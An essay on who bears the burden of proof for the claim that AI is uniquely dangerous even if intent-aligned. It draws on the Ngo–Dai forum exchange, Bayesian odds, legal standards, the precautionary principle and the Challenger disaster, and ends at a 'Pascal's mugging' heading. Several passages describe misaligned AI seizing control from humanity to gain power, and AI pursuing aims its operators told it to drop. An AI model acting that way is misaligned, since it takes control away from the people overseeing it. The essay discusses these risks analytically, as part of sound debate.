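# Who must prove what when a technology is said to be uniquely dangerous even if built with good intent

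## What the dispute is about

A unique-danger claim is the claim that a technology is more dangerous than any earlier one. Such claims tend to be about technologies that nobody has built yet or that people have only begun to use, so there is little direct record to check them against. People who disagree about such a claim soon also disagree about who has to produce the evidence, how probable the claim was before anyone produced any, and how much would be enough. An unusually demanding version is that very capable AI would be more dangerous than anything before it even if the people who build it mean well and it does what they want.

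The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about AI risk for years, discussed the question in roughly these terms in May 2020, in the comments under a post on LessWrong, an online forum. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) had considered what would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) arrived as many cooperating systems instead of one. Dai, who expected most kinds of AGI to be unsafe for many separate reasons, asked what Ngo meant by calling one design "safer" than another. Ngo asked whether those reasons would still convince someone who had given up the better-known arguments, such as Paul Christiano's about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Dai thought they would. He answered that if Christiano was wrong, that only meant somebody had managed to build an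 "intent-aligned" AGI, one that tries to do what its operators want, and that he had written many of his own arguments with that case in mind.

Dai guessed that the disagreement came down to "priors and burden of proof", and Ngo agreed. Ngo wrote that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a way the world might end, and that Dai was proposing something "more dangerous than anything else has ever been, even if it's intent-aligned". Ngo thought this was an incredibly bold claim that needed equally strong support. Dai did not think it was bold, because he saw it as extending a historical trend. But the wording was Ngo's, and it was stronger than what Dai had written, which was only that making something smarter than humans is dangerous unless people know exactly what they are doing, including on the social and political side. When Dai defended Ngo's wording, he quoted the first half and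 addressed the half about intent alignment in a parenthesis.

### Dangerous, more dangerous, and dangerous when obedient

Ngo's sentence combines claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the technology is dangerous. To support it, someone has to show how the technology could cause serious harm and give some reason to think it will. An accident record is enough, or, for an untried technology, a mechanism that holds up under testing. Cars, scaffolding and chlorine gas all count as dangerous by this standard, and nobody has to compare them with anything.

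Calling a technology uniquely dangerous means comparing it with others, which requires a measure of danger. Cigarettes have killed far more people than nuclear weapons have, yet most people would call nuclear weapons the more dangerous invention, because they are judging by the worst that could happen rather than by deaths so far. Showing that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't show that it is uniquely dangerous, since nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens could cause one too. Anyone making that claim also has to estimate the danger from those technologies.

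The conditional claim is that AI would be more dangerous than any earlier technology even if it were intent-aligned. This can be false while the plain unique-danger claim is true, as some invented figures show. Suppose the worst earlier technology carried a 5% chance of global catastrophe. Suppose AI carries a 20% chance if it pursues aims its operators do not want and a 1% chance if it does what they want, and that the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance is half of 20% plus half of 1%, or 10.5%. On these figures AI is the most dangerous technology so far, but the conditional claim is false because 1% is less than 5%. The conditional claim implies the plain one, provided that misaligned AI is no safer than intent-aligned AI. The conditional claim is therefore harder to establish, and it is the one Ngo called bold.

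Much of the best-known evidence for danger from AI has no bearing on this dispute. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers misaligned and aligned AI separately. A misaligned system pursues aims its operator does not want. The paper's main argument about such systems is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a misaligned system capable of taking control from humanity would usually have a reason to do so. The paper treats this argument as credible but not established, and the argument applies only when the system's goals differ from people's. For aligned AI, the paper argues instead that a system strong enough to dominate humanity and loyal to its operators would give those few people more power than anyone can safely hold.

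The arguments from misalignment and misuse share little beyond a premise about how capable the system would be. Evidence that AI systems are hard to control strengthens the fear of misalignment but somewhat weakens the fear of misuse, because nobody can carry out a plan for dictatorship through a system that will not follow it. Even a strong case for misuse would not by itself show that AI is more dangerous than other technologies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the philosopher Simon Friederich's view that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI might have power far beyond what any present technology gives. Concluding from this that AI is also more dangerous requires the further premise that people would use the power badly or lose control of events in some other way.

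### Whose intentions

The phrase "intent-aligned" follows alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, under which an AI system is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property "intent alignment", a more specific name. The definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. Christiano compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the employer wants, but who may misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. An assistant who buys apples because they think the employer likes them is still aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Similarly, an aligned AI system could build an unaligned one while trying to build another aligned one.

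Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what the operator wants" refers to. Dai objected that the narrow definition moved urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation, out of "alignment" and into mere "competence", where they would look less important. This helps to explain why Ngo took the words "even if it's intent-aligned" to set aside a central reason for worry, while Dai took them to set aside one problem among many.

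Neither the definition nor the phrase "its makers mean well" covers everyone whose intentions count. Suppose a company builds a model to write software and wants nobody harmed, but a customer asks it to help attack a hospital's computers. If the model complies, the harm comes from the customer's aims, even though the developer meant well and the model did what the customer wanted. If it refuses, it does what the developer wants but not what the customer wants. A system can meet Christiano's definition with respect to one person and fail it with respect to another, so a claim that an AI is "aligned" is incomplete until it names the person.

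*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the ways AI could do severe harm partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm it did not foresee, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would not have prevented the harm.

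If misalignment is excluded, the conditional claim has to rest on the other risks in the list. Mistakes will probably not support it much. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. They also warn that the risk areas overlap and do not cover every possibility. Because they define misuse as going against the developer's wishes, their definition leaves out a developer who wants to seize power with its own obedient system, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would count the same act as a catastrophe of misuse. The conditional claim excludes that developer if it specifies well-meaning makers, but not if it specifies only intent alignment.

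### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim. If the side that bears it fails to do so, the other side's position stands. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden, so the defence can win without calling any witnesses, and an acquittal does not commit anyone to believing that the defendant is innocent. The standard of proof is separate from the burden and sets how strong the support must be to meet it.

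The standard of proof decided the case of a 12-year-old boy in New York. In 1967 a family court judge found that he had taken $112 from a woman's pocketbook in a locker. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the accusation must be more probable than not. The boy's lawyer objected that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge agreed but still found against the boy, who faced up to six years in a training school. In 1970 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in *In re Winship*, holding that a child accused of a crime has the same right as an adult to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The standard had changed, but the evidence and the party that bore the burden were the same. Justice Harlan wrote in a separate opinion that the choice of standard depends on how bad each possible error would be. In a lawsuit over money, a wrong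 verdict is about as bad for either side. In a criminal case, he wrote, society considers it far worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

The burden of proof does not always fall on the accuser. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives had sued a food distributor for unpaid overtime, and the law required the company to prove that they were exempt. The lower courts had demanded "clear and convincing" evidence. The justices unanimously lowered the standard to a preponderance of the evidence but left the burden with the company.

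Ngo places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the mechanism, and raises the standard with the boldness of the claim. Dai replies that the claim is not bold, which disputes how high the standard should be but leaves open who has to meet it. The courtroom comparison is limited because a court knows in advance what happens if the prosecution fails (the defendant goes free), whereas people dispute what the default is for AI. If nobody shows that AI is uniquely dangerous, it might follow that people should believe it is no worse than earlier technologies, or that companies may go on building it, and someone could accept either conclusion without the other.

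### Starting odds and evidence

Whether a claim is bold depends on its prior, the probability someone gives it before considering the evidence in question. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, explains with an example about weather how a prior and new evidence combine. Suppose it snows on January 1 in one year out of four. The prior probability of snow is 25%, and the odds are 1 to 3, one chance for snow against three chances for no snow. On December 25 a meteorologist looks at fresh data. The strength of the data is their likelihood ratio: how many times more probable they are if snow is coming than if it is not. Here the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, takes a simple form in odds:

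prior odds × likelihood ratio = updated odds

or, for a hypothesis H and evidence e,

[P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(e | H) / P(e | not H)] = P(H | e) / P(not H | e)

where P(e | H) means the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. One third times 3 is 1, so the updated odds of snow are 1 to 1, or 50%. Had the ratio been one half, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%.

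The strength of a finding as evidence depends only on the ratio between how often it turns up when the hypothesis is true and how often it turns up when the hypothesis is false. A finding that turns up in just 1 true case in 100 is strong evidence if it turns up in 1 false case in 1,000, because the ratio is 10. A finding that turns up in 1 true case in 5 and 4 false cases in 5 counts against the hypothesis, because the ratio is one quarter, even though it is more common in true cases than the first finding. A plausible story of how a technology could end in disaster is therefore weak evidence that the technology is dangerous if people could tell equally plausible stories about technologies that proved safe.

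Standards of proof can also be expressed as odds. A preponderance of the evidence means updated odds above 1 to 1. Kaplow supposes, for illustration, that clear and convincing evidence means a probability above 75%, or odds above 3 to 1, and that proof beyond a reasonable doubt means 90% or 95%, odds of 9 to 1 or 19 to 1. Evidence meets a standard if its likelihood ratio exceeds the required odds multiplied by the prior odds against the claim. With prior odds of 1 to 3, the snow claim needs a ratio above 3 to meet the preponderance standard, which the December data just miss, and a ratio above 27 to meet a 90% standard.

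So two people can agree about the evidence and the standard and still reach opposite verdicts. If one gives a unique-danger claim a prior of 1 in 4, the other gives it 1 in 100, and both accept that the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20, the first ends at odds of 20 to 3, about 87%, and the second at 20 to 99, about 17%. Ngo and Dai put no figures on their priors, but Dai suspected a gap of this kind between them.

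## The view that whoever claims the danger must prove it

Ngo put the burden of proof on Dai partly because he thought almost all arguments are bad and can fail in many ways. Arguments about the future are worse than most, he wrote, because the people making them have to invent concepts for things that do not exist yet. He concluded that people should give a new argument of this kind very little credence, however persuasive it sounds, and move to a moderate probability only after someone has put a lot of work into the argument, its assumptions and the ways it might be wrong.

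### The logistic curve

Ngo pictured credence rising with scrutiny along a logistic curve, which is almost flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. He placed most of Dai's arguments on the first flat stretch because most of them had not had even one blog post that criticised them or set out their key assumptions. He considered a blog post about the lowest standard anyone could apply. It might be enough for a claim that is easy to check, but not for the claim that some effect will decide humanity's whole future despite everything people try once the problem becomes apparent. Ngo wanted to withhold high credence for now, without dismissing the arguments out of hand.

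He gave no formula, but Bayes' rule produces a curve of this shape. Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and independent pieces of evidence come in, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability goes from 0.1% to 1%, then to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The first piece of evidence adds less than one percentage point and the third adds 41, although they are equally strong. In symbols,

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

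where x is the natural logarithm of the odds, and each piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to x.

Surviving criticism can count as evidence in this sense. If sound arguments survive a serious round of criticism nine times in ten and unsound ones three times in ten, survival has a likelihood ratio of 3 and failure a ratio of one seventh. Neither ratio applies to an argument that nobody has criticised.

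But the curve has a long flat stretch only if the claim starts with a low probability. At a prior of 25%, a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability to 77%. Someone with a high prior, as Dai said he had, could accept everything Ngo wrote about scrutiny and still find the danger likely after one good argument. The curve shows how a sceptic should be persuaded, on the assumption that people should start out as sceptics.

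A conclusion can be true even when an argument for it is bad. Dai called the case for AI risk "highly disjunctive", meaning that any one of many separate arguments would be enough. If thirty independent arguments each had a 2% chance of being right, there would be a 45% chance that at least one was. Ngo replied that arguments with common premises tend to fail together, which would make the combined chance much lower. He also took the length of one of Dai's lists, which had thirty items, as a sign of low average quality.

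*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI voiced by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If each premise were independent and 90% likely to be true, an argument of average length would hold up about 54% of the time for the pessimists and 56% for the optimists. That gap is too small to favour either side, and Ngo's warning about the many ways such arguments can fail applies to the optimists almost as much. The paper suggests that the pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length, which would mean they were already acting as if the burden of proof were theirs.

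Optimists' arguments have had little scrutiny too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues observed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that scholars had published analyses of the danger, while doubters mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. They reconstructed the popular objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and found no evidence for one of its premises, that such talk drives hype and investment. A defender of Ngo's view can answer that doubters don't need an argument, since their position stands if the other side fails. That is right about the burden of proof, but it doesn't make the doubters' own arguments any better, and nobody can estimate the probability of the danger from which side failed to prove its case.

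### Who does the work

Part of the dispute was over who should do the work of improving the argument. Dai offered to revise his posts if Ngo would tell him which objections people actually had. He said he was too lazy and had too many other interests to write long papers answering every possible counterargument. Ngo expected that he would raise an objection, Dai would say he had meant something else, and they would repeat this a dozen times or more. Dai would then have fixed only the faults Ngo happened to spot. Ngo mostly wanted Dai to write one post that made a more compelling case, and ideally a series or a paper.

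Probably the best practical reason for putting the burden on the person who claims the danger is that disaster stories take much less work to produce than to refute. The person making the claim knows what it means and can write it down once. Otherwise, doubters would have to work out and refute every alarming idea that anyone posted.

A low starting credence can keep anyone from looking. The post *Rock is Strong* retells a story by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, about a security guard at a pillow shop that almost never gets robbed. Whenever the guard hears a noise and checks, it is the wind. A guard who concludes that it is always the wind will be right nearly every time but no use to the shop. "Most alarming arguments are false" is the same kind of rule. Ngo avoided the guard's mistake by leaving room for his credence to rise and by reading three of Dai's posts himself. The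 rule works less well when the person raising the alarm has little time and nobody else is willing to check.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, gave another reason for expecting alarms to fade. He wrote that people who first hear of a possible threat to human survival can reasonably give it a probability of something like 10%, and then expect a 90% chance that clearer understanding will make it less worrying. People can study climate change with tested models and historical records, but for misaligned AI they had fuzzy analogies, abstract arguments and observations of systems that would probably be very different from later ones. So AI might rank high among feared threats mainly because it is hard to analyse.

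That is a reason to seek clarity, but not to lower the 10% in advance. If full understanding would move the figure to either 0% or 100%, a credence of 10% already implies a 90% chance that it will fall to 0%. Garfinkel himself thought it coherent to expect to become less worried and still, in the meantime, worry more about AI than about better-understood risks. He added that he started from a low prior and needed arguments to raise it, while some people seemed to start near 50%.

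### Metatheology

After reading the three posts, Ngo told Dai that his abstractions were too high-level for anyone to be confident that they applied, or even made sense. He asked Dai to imagine someone born a thousand years ago talking about the future. That person might say that the most important task was progress in "metatheology", or that the corruption of honour threatened human existence. Or they might predict that instant communication would bring such economies of scale that countries would have to nationalise all their resources.

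Each of these worries mimics one of Dai's posts, which covered metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it), the corruption of human values, and economies of scale among AGIs. The imaginary medieval speaker could have been sincere and intelligent and still have talked nonsense, with no way of noticing. Ngo thought that people today could distinguish their position from the medieval speaker's only by describing their concepts more clearly than that speaker could have. He wanted an account of metaphilosophy so clear that anyone who tried to write an equally clear account of metatheology would discover in the process that the idea was useless. He conceded that this target might be too high, but thought people should keep it in mind.

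The comparison weakens claims that depend on new concepts more than claims that use familiar ones. Someone in the year 1020 who predicted that weapons would keep getting more destructive would have been right, and would have needed no new concept to say so. Dai's basic claim about the danger of making something smarter than humans is closer to that prediction than to metatheology, but his account of how the harm would happen is closer to metatheology. Even the medieval speaker's third worry was half right, which shows that forecasters may foresee a large change and still be wrong about its effects. Instant communication did arrive and change economies, but it did not force countries to nationalise everything.

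Ngo does not seem to have withdrawn the rule since. In September 2020 he published *AGI safety from first principles*, a long report he wrote because he was dissatisfied with the existing arguments that AGI would be dangerous. It sets out its premises one by one, much as he had asked Dai to do. It is mainly about AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, so it does little to settle the conditional claim.

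### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

Ngo's demand that an "incredibly bold claim" have "correspondingly thorough support" is close to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in his essay on miracles (1748) that we should believe a report of a miracle only if its falsehood would be a greater miracle. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the idea in terms of probability in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), arguing that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs. Marcello Truzzi, an American sociologist who studied claims of the paranormal, wrote in 1978 that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the present wording famous in his television series *Cosmos* (1980), while discussing reports of visitors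 from other planets.

In the debate about AI, people often make this demand without using the slogan. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, called fear of extinction by AI unscientific. He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complained that the only answer he got was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He had a reason to set a high standard, because some of the people he was criticising wanted a ban on AI development or even airstrikes on data centres.

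The request for a test is fair, but some parts of the claim are easier to test than others. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not refute a forecast of a 10% chance of one. Researchers can test the premises, for instance by checking whether AI systems pursue aims that their operators have told them to drop. The same experiments would test Andreessen's assertion that AI has no goals because it is not alive. He added that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. These claims go well beyond saying that the alarmed side has failed to prove its case. Truzzi argued in 1987 that a doubter who says only that a claim is unproved has nothing to prove, but one who says that it is false has made a claim and has to support it. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, also saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objected that Andreessen had called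 his opponents a cult instead of answering them.

Andreessen accepted that AI would, "no question", make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, and he relied on existing laws and defensive uses of AI to contain it. This misuse of obedient AI is the case closest to the conditional claim. He disputed only the size of the danger here, and did not ask for a testable hypothesis.

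"Extraordinary" can mean improbable or momentous. Only improbability raises the amount of evidence needed for belief. Suppose one in a hundred of a hospital's patients has a fatal disease, one in a hundred has a harmless one, and the tests for the two are equally reliable. A positive result should be equally convincing in both cases. The severity of the disease affects what the patient should do, including whether to pay for a second test.

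People easily confuse these meanings because momentous things are often rare. Few events decide the future of humanity, so the prior for a claim that one will is usually low. Ngo's sentence about effects that will be pivotal "despite whatever efforts people will make" contains both ideas. The condition that everyone's efforts will fail makes the claim less probable, as any added condition would, but the scale of the effect does not.

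The geologist David Deming, in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016), complained that Sagan had never defined "extraordinary" and that people were using his maxim to dismiss anything new. On his reading of Hume, a claim is extraordinary only if an enormous body of existing observations directly contradicts it, as with a dead man returning to life. Claims that are merely novel, or that go against a consensus, do not qualify. Extraordinary evidence is then a very large number of observations supporting the claim, not a special kind of evidence.

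The unique-danger claim about AI is not extraordinary by that definition, since nobody has a mass of observations of superhuman AI doing no harm. But Deming's definition is too narrow to settle the starting probability. No observation contradicts the claim that a particular ticket will win next week's lottery, yet the claim is almost certainly false. A claim can be improbable because it describes only one of many possible outcomes. Whether the unique-danger claim is improbable for that reason depends on which earlier cases are the right comparison.

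### A lottery number in the newspaper

The lottery also shows how easily evidence can overcome a tiny prior probability. If a lottery sells ten million tickets, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. Yet when a newspaper reports that number 4,820,917 won, readers rightly believe it.

Suppose the newspaper gets the winning number wrong once in a thousand draws. If 4,820,917 did win, the chance that the paper prints it is 0.999. If another number won, the paper prints 4,820,917 only if it makes a mistake and the mistake happens to produce that number out of roughly ten million wrong ones. The chance of that is about 1 in 10 billion, so the likelihood ratio is about 10 billion. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 10 million gives updated odds of about 1,000 to 1 that the report is true. The maxim still holds, since the evidence is extraordinarily strong, but that evidence is one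 line of newsprint, so a very improbable claim does not always need a large body of evidence.

Two cases from Laplace show what this trust depends on. In both, a witness tells the truth nine times in ten. In the first, someone draws one ticket from an urn holding the numbers 1 to 1,000, and the witness reports number 79. A mistaken witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers, so the report is 90% likely to be true. In the second, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the witness reports white. The prior probability is again 1 in 1,000, but now every false report about a black ball is "white". The likelihood ratio is only 9, so the updated odds are 9 to 999, and the report is less than 1% likely to be true. The witness is equally reliable in both cases, but the second report should be disbelieved because every mistake about a black ball produces the same remarkable answer.

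A speculative argument for catastrophe resembles the report of the white ball. A good share of mistaken arguments are arguments for catastrophe, rather than being spread evenly over ten million conclusions, because people look for such arguments, since catastrophe matters, and repeat the alarming ones. Suppose a persuasive case for disaster would turn up 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not. Its likelihood ratio is 2, which raises a prior of 1% only to about 2%. Arguments about unprecedented technologies also lack the long record that a newspaper has for lottery draws, where ticket holders complain if it prints the wrong number.

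Arguments that a technology is safe are also prone to error. Companies that sell the technology have reasons to make such arguments whether or not it is safe, so even a persuasive one may be weak evidence.

### Cowen and Alexander on uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a different reason for distrusting persuasive stories of doom. In his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argued that nobody can foresee the long-run or even medium-run effects of a radical technology, just as nobody had much idea at the start what printing or fossil fuels would bring. He therefore recommended responding to predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He added that destruction is easier than creation and also easier to describe. People who reason about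 the future from a blank slate can easily say how everything will blow up but struggle to say how it will hold together, so they grow more pessimistic the longer they talk, whatever the truth is.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The situation would be extremely uncertain, and nobody would find that reassuring.

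Alexander tried several ways of making Cowen's argument work. In one version, inventions almost never threaten humanity, so only a strong case could shift the low base rate. Alexander answered that choosing different past cases gives the opposite base rate. Another version counts extinction as one of a hundred possibilities and so assigns it a 1% chance. This fails because the possibilities are not equally likely or equally specific. The aliens might want to study humans, convert them, buy uranium from them or colonise Venus, and a writer could keep adding harmless possibilities until the chance of an attack fell below any figure. A third version assigns no chance to anything that nobody has proved. Alexander compared it to doctors who, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, found no study showing that the virus spread between people and told the public not to worry.

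Alexander is right that ignorance is no evidence of safety. Cowen's agnosticism can lower the probability of each detailed story of how AI ends the world, because detailed stories about the future seldom come true, but it can't lower the probability that AI ends the world somehow, including in ways nobody has thought of. Cowen also abandoned his agnosticism when he predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. His point about destruction being easier to describe holds up better against the criticism. It is a reason to discount a convincing story of doom as evidence, but it is no guide to how probable doom was before anyone told the story.

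Alexander then said that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. He himself put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%. But 50% is no more neutral than 1%. Splitting the probability evenly between extinction and no extinction gives extinction one half, while splitting it evenly among extinction, some lesser lasting disaster and neither gives it one third. He had found the same problem when counting the aliens' possible motives.

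His reply also left out part of Cowen's case. Cowen thought that the long period of stability Americans had known was ending anyway, so standing still was not an option. He expected AI to bring large benefits, including help with other threats to human survival, and saw no prospect of an international agreement to hold it back. He recommended going ahead for these reasons, not because uncertainty made AI safe, and he supported work on alignment and had funded some. Someone who gave AI a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe could still accept this case if they thought the alternatives were worse. Cowen did not put a figure on the risk from AI or from the alternatives.

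## The view that whoever builds the technology must prove it safe

The opposite view puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger. A company with a product to sell is better placed than the public to investigate the risk, even though alarming stories may take less work to invent than to refute. The maker of a chemical knows what is in it, can pay for tests and will earn the profits. The people who have traces of it in their blood did not agree to the risk and may never hear of it. If somebody else has to prove harm before anyone acts, the maker has a good reason not to look for it.

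In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the legal scholar Noah Sachs argued that US chemicals law wrongly put the burden of proof on the regulator. Under a 1976 act, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and companies could sell new chemicals without testing them for toxicity. In 35 years the agency restricted five of the some 84,000 chemicals that had come onto the market. It tried to ban most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer, but a court struck down the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not fully analysed the costs and benefits of milder measures. Congress amended the act in 2016. The European Union reversed the burden in 2006, and a company that makes or imports ten tons or more of a chemical there must submit basic toxicity data before selling any.

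### Weak and strong precaution

Lawyers and philosophers discuss this reversal as the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The best-known weak version comes from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where 172 countries agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This allows governments to act before the proof is complete, but the Rio text does not specify who should produce the evidence. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called weak versions unobjectionable, since people buckle their seat belts without expecting to crash. Ngo could accept the Rio wording too, because it rules out only the demand for certainty.

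About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the best-known strong version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Their statement, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. It adds that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

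Sachs thinks this wording is too broad because it covers trivial threats. His own version applies only to serious threats, and only where there is credible evidence of a risk. Requiring credible evidence leaves some of the burden with the person who raises the alarm. Dai would still have to show that his worry was credible, which Ngo's imaginary medieval expert on metatheology probably could not do. But Dai would have to show much less than Ngo asked for, and the builder would then have to prove the technology safe.

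The Wingspread statement also sets no standard of proof. Sachs leaves the standard to legislators, who could require a builder to show that there is no substantial risk, that the benefits outweigh the harm, or only that the product meets a fixed safety rule. So people who agree that builders bear the burden can still disagree about almost every product. Most products would pass if builders had to show only that they were more likely safe than not, but none would pass if builders had to show that they were certainly safe.

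### Whether precaution forbids itself

Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every option, including precaution. In one of his examples, US regulators wanted to lower the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst assumptions, the old limit could lead to more than 100 deaths a year. But the new limit would each year cost over $200 million and might save as few as six lives. Expensive rules can also kill people by making them poorer. One disputed estimate is that every $7 million of cost leads to one death, or nearly 30 deaths a year in this case. Higher water bills might also drive some households to private wells with worse contamination. Either limit could lead to deaths, so anyone who insists on proof of safety has to reject both.

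Medicines raise the same difficulty, because long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from people who will die waiting. Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people focus on the new, vivid risk and overlook the risks of blocking the technology.

Sachs answered that Sunstein had stretched the principle to cover any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high economic cost, which few of its defenders want. His better reply comes from licensing law. If anyone may perform surgery, incompetent surgeons will kill some patients, but requiring a licence reduces the number of surgeons, and some patients will die because they cannot find one. All fifty US states nevertheless require a licence and make applicants prove that they are qualified. Lawmakers can also soften a ban where it would do most harm. The countries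 that negotiated a global ban on the insecticide DDT in 2001 made an exception for mosquito control, because mosquitoes spread malaria.

Licensing shows that the strong principle need not paralyse anyone. But the states had to judge that untrained surgeons were a worse danger than too few surgeons before they could settle who had to prove what, and Sunstein is right that the principle cannot supply that judgment. Sachs would accept a law that let a builder win by showing that the benefits outweigh the harm. Under such a law, an AI company could argue, as Cowen did, that AI would help with other threats to human survival, but it would have to supply the figures that Cowen left out.

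Sachs would not apply the strong principle everywhere. An earthquake has no proponent who could bear the burden of proof, and chainsaws have little need of licensing when lawsuits and insurance already work reasonably well. To decide where the principle applies, he would ask, among other things, whether the people at risk had consented and whether those responsible could pay for the harm afterwards. In a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, the victims would not have consented and those responsible could not pay.

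### Big bang, low bar

How strong the proof of safety must be depends partly on what happens if it is wrong. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms examine many healthy people with chest pain because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary examination. Criminal courts instead risk letting guilty people go free because, as Justice Harlan wrote in *In re Winship*, convicting an innocent person is far worse. Harlan used the unequal harms of the two errors to choose a standard of proof, and Price concluded that such differences also justify unequal burdens of proof.

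Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in its booster rockets because of the cold. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the boosters, had warned six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, they argued for hours for a delay because freezing weather was forecast, and at first their managers agreed. Then one NASA official said he was appalled, another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the managers overruled their engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been required to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally someone had to show that it was safe.

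NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, found that NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in more than 270 years of daily flights. It lost *Challenger* on the 25th flight. At least one loss in 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate (about 22%) as under the managers' (0.025%), so the accident favoured the engineers' estimate. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights.

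The engineers had an unusually good case, however. As Price acknowledges, they had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has yet designed the AI that people most fear. They were also only asking NASA to wait for a warmer day, which would have meant some expense and embarrassment. Halting AI development would mean far greater losses, so it may require stronger evidence than postponing a launch.

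For AI, Price suggests a much stricter limit than NASA's. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that could end the species. Nobody could now show that a technology that doesn't exist yet is that safe, so whoever bears the burden of proof under this standard loses.

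Price's practical demand is milder. He was answering a 2023 editorial in which the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and he wanted the editors to take the risk seriously. It makes sense to require little evidence for that, because paying attention takes little effort. Halting an industry should require more evidence, and how much more depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm of a missed danger.

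His argument is also about what people should do rather than what they should believe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject a drug because the maker sent too little data, without finding that the drug is poisonous. Likewise, AI companies could fail to prove their systems safe without anyone having shown that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

### Pascal's mugging

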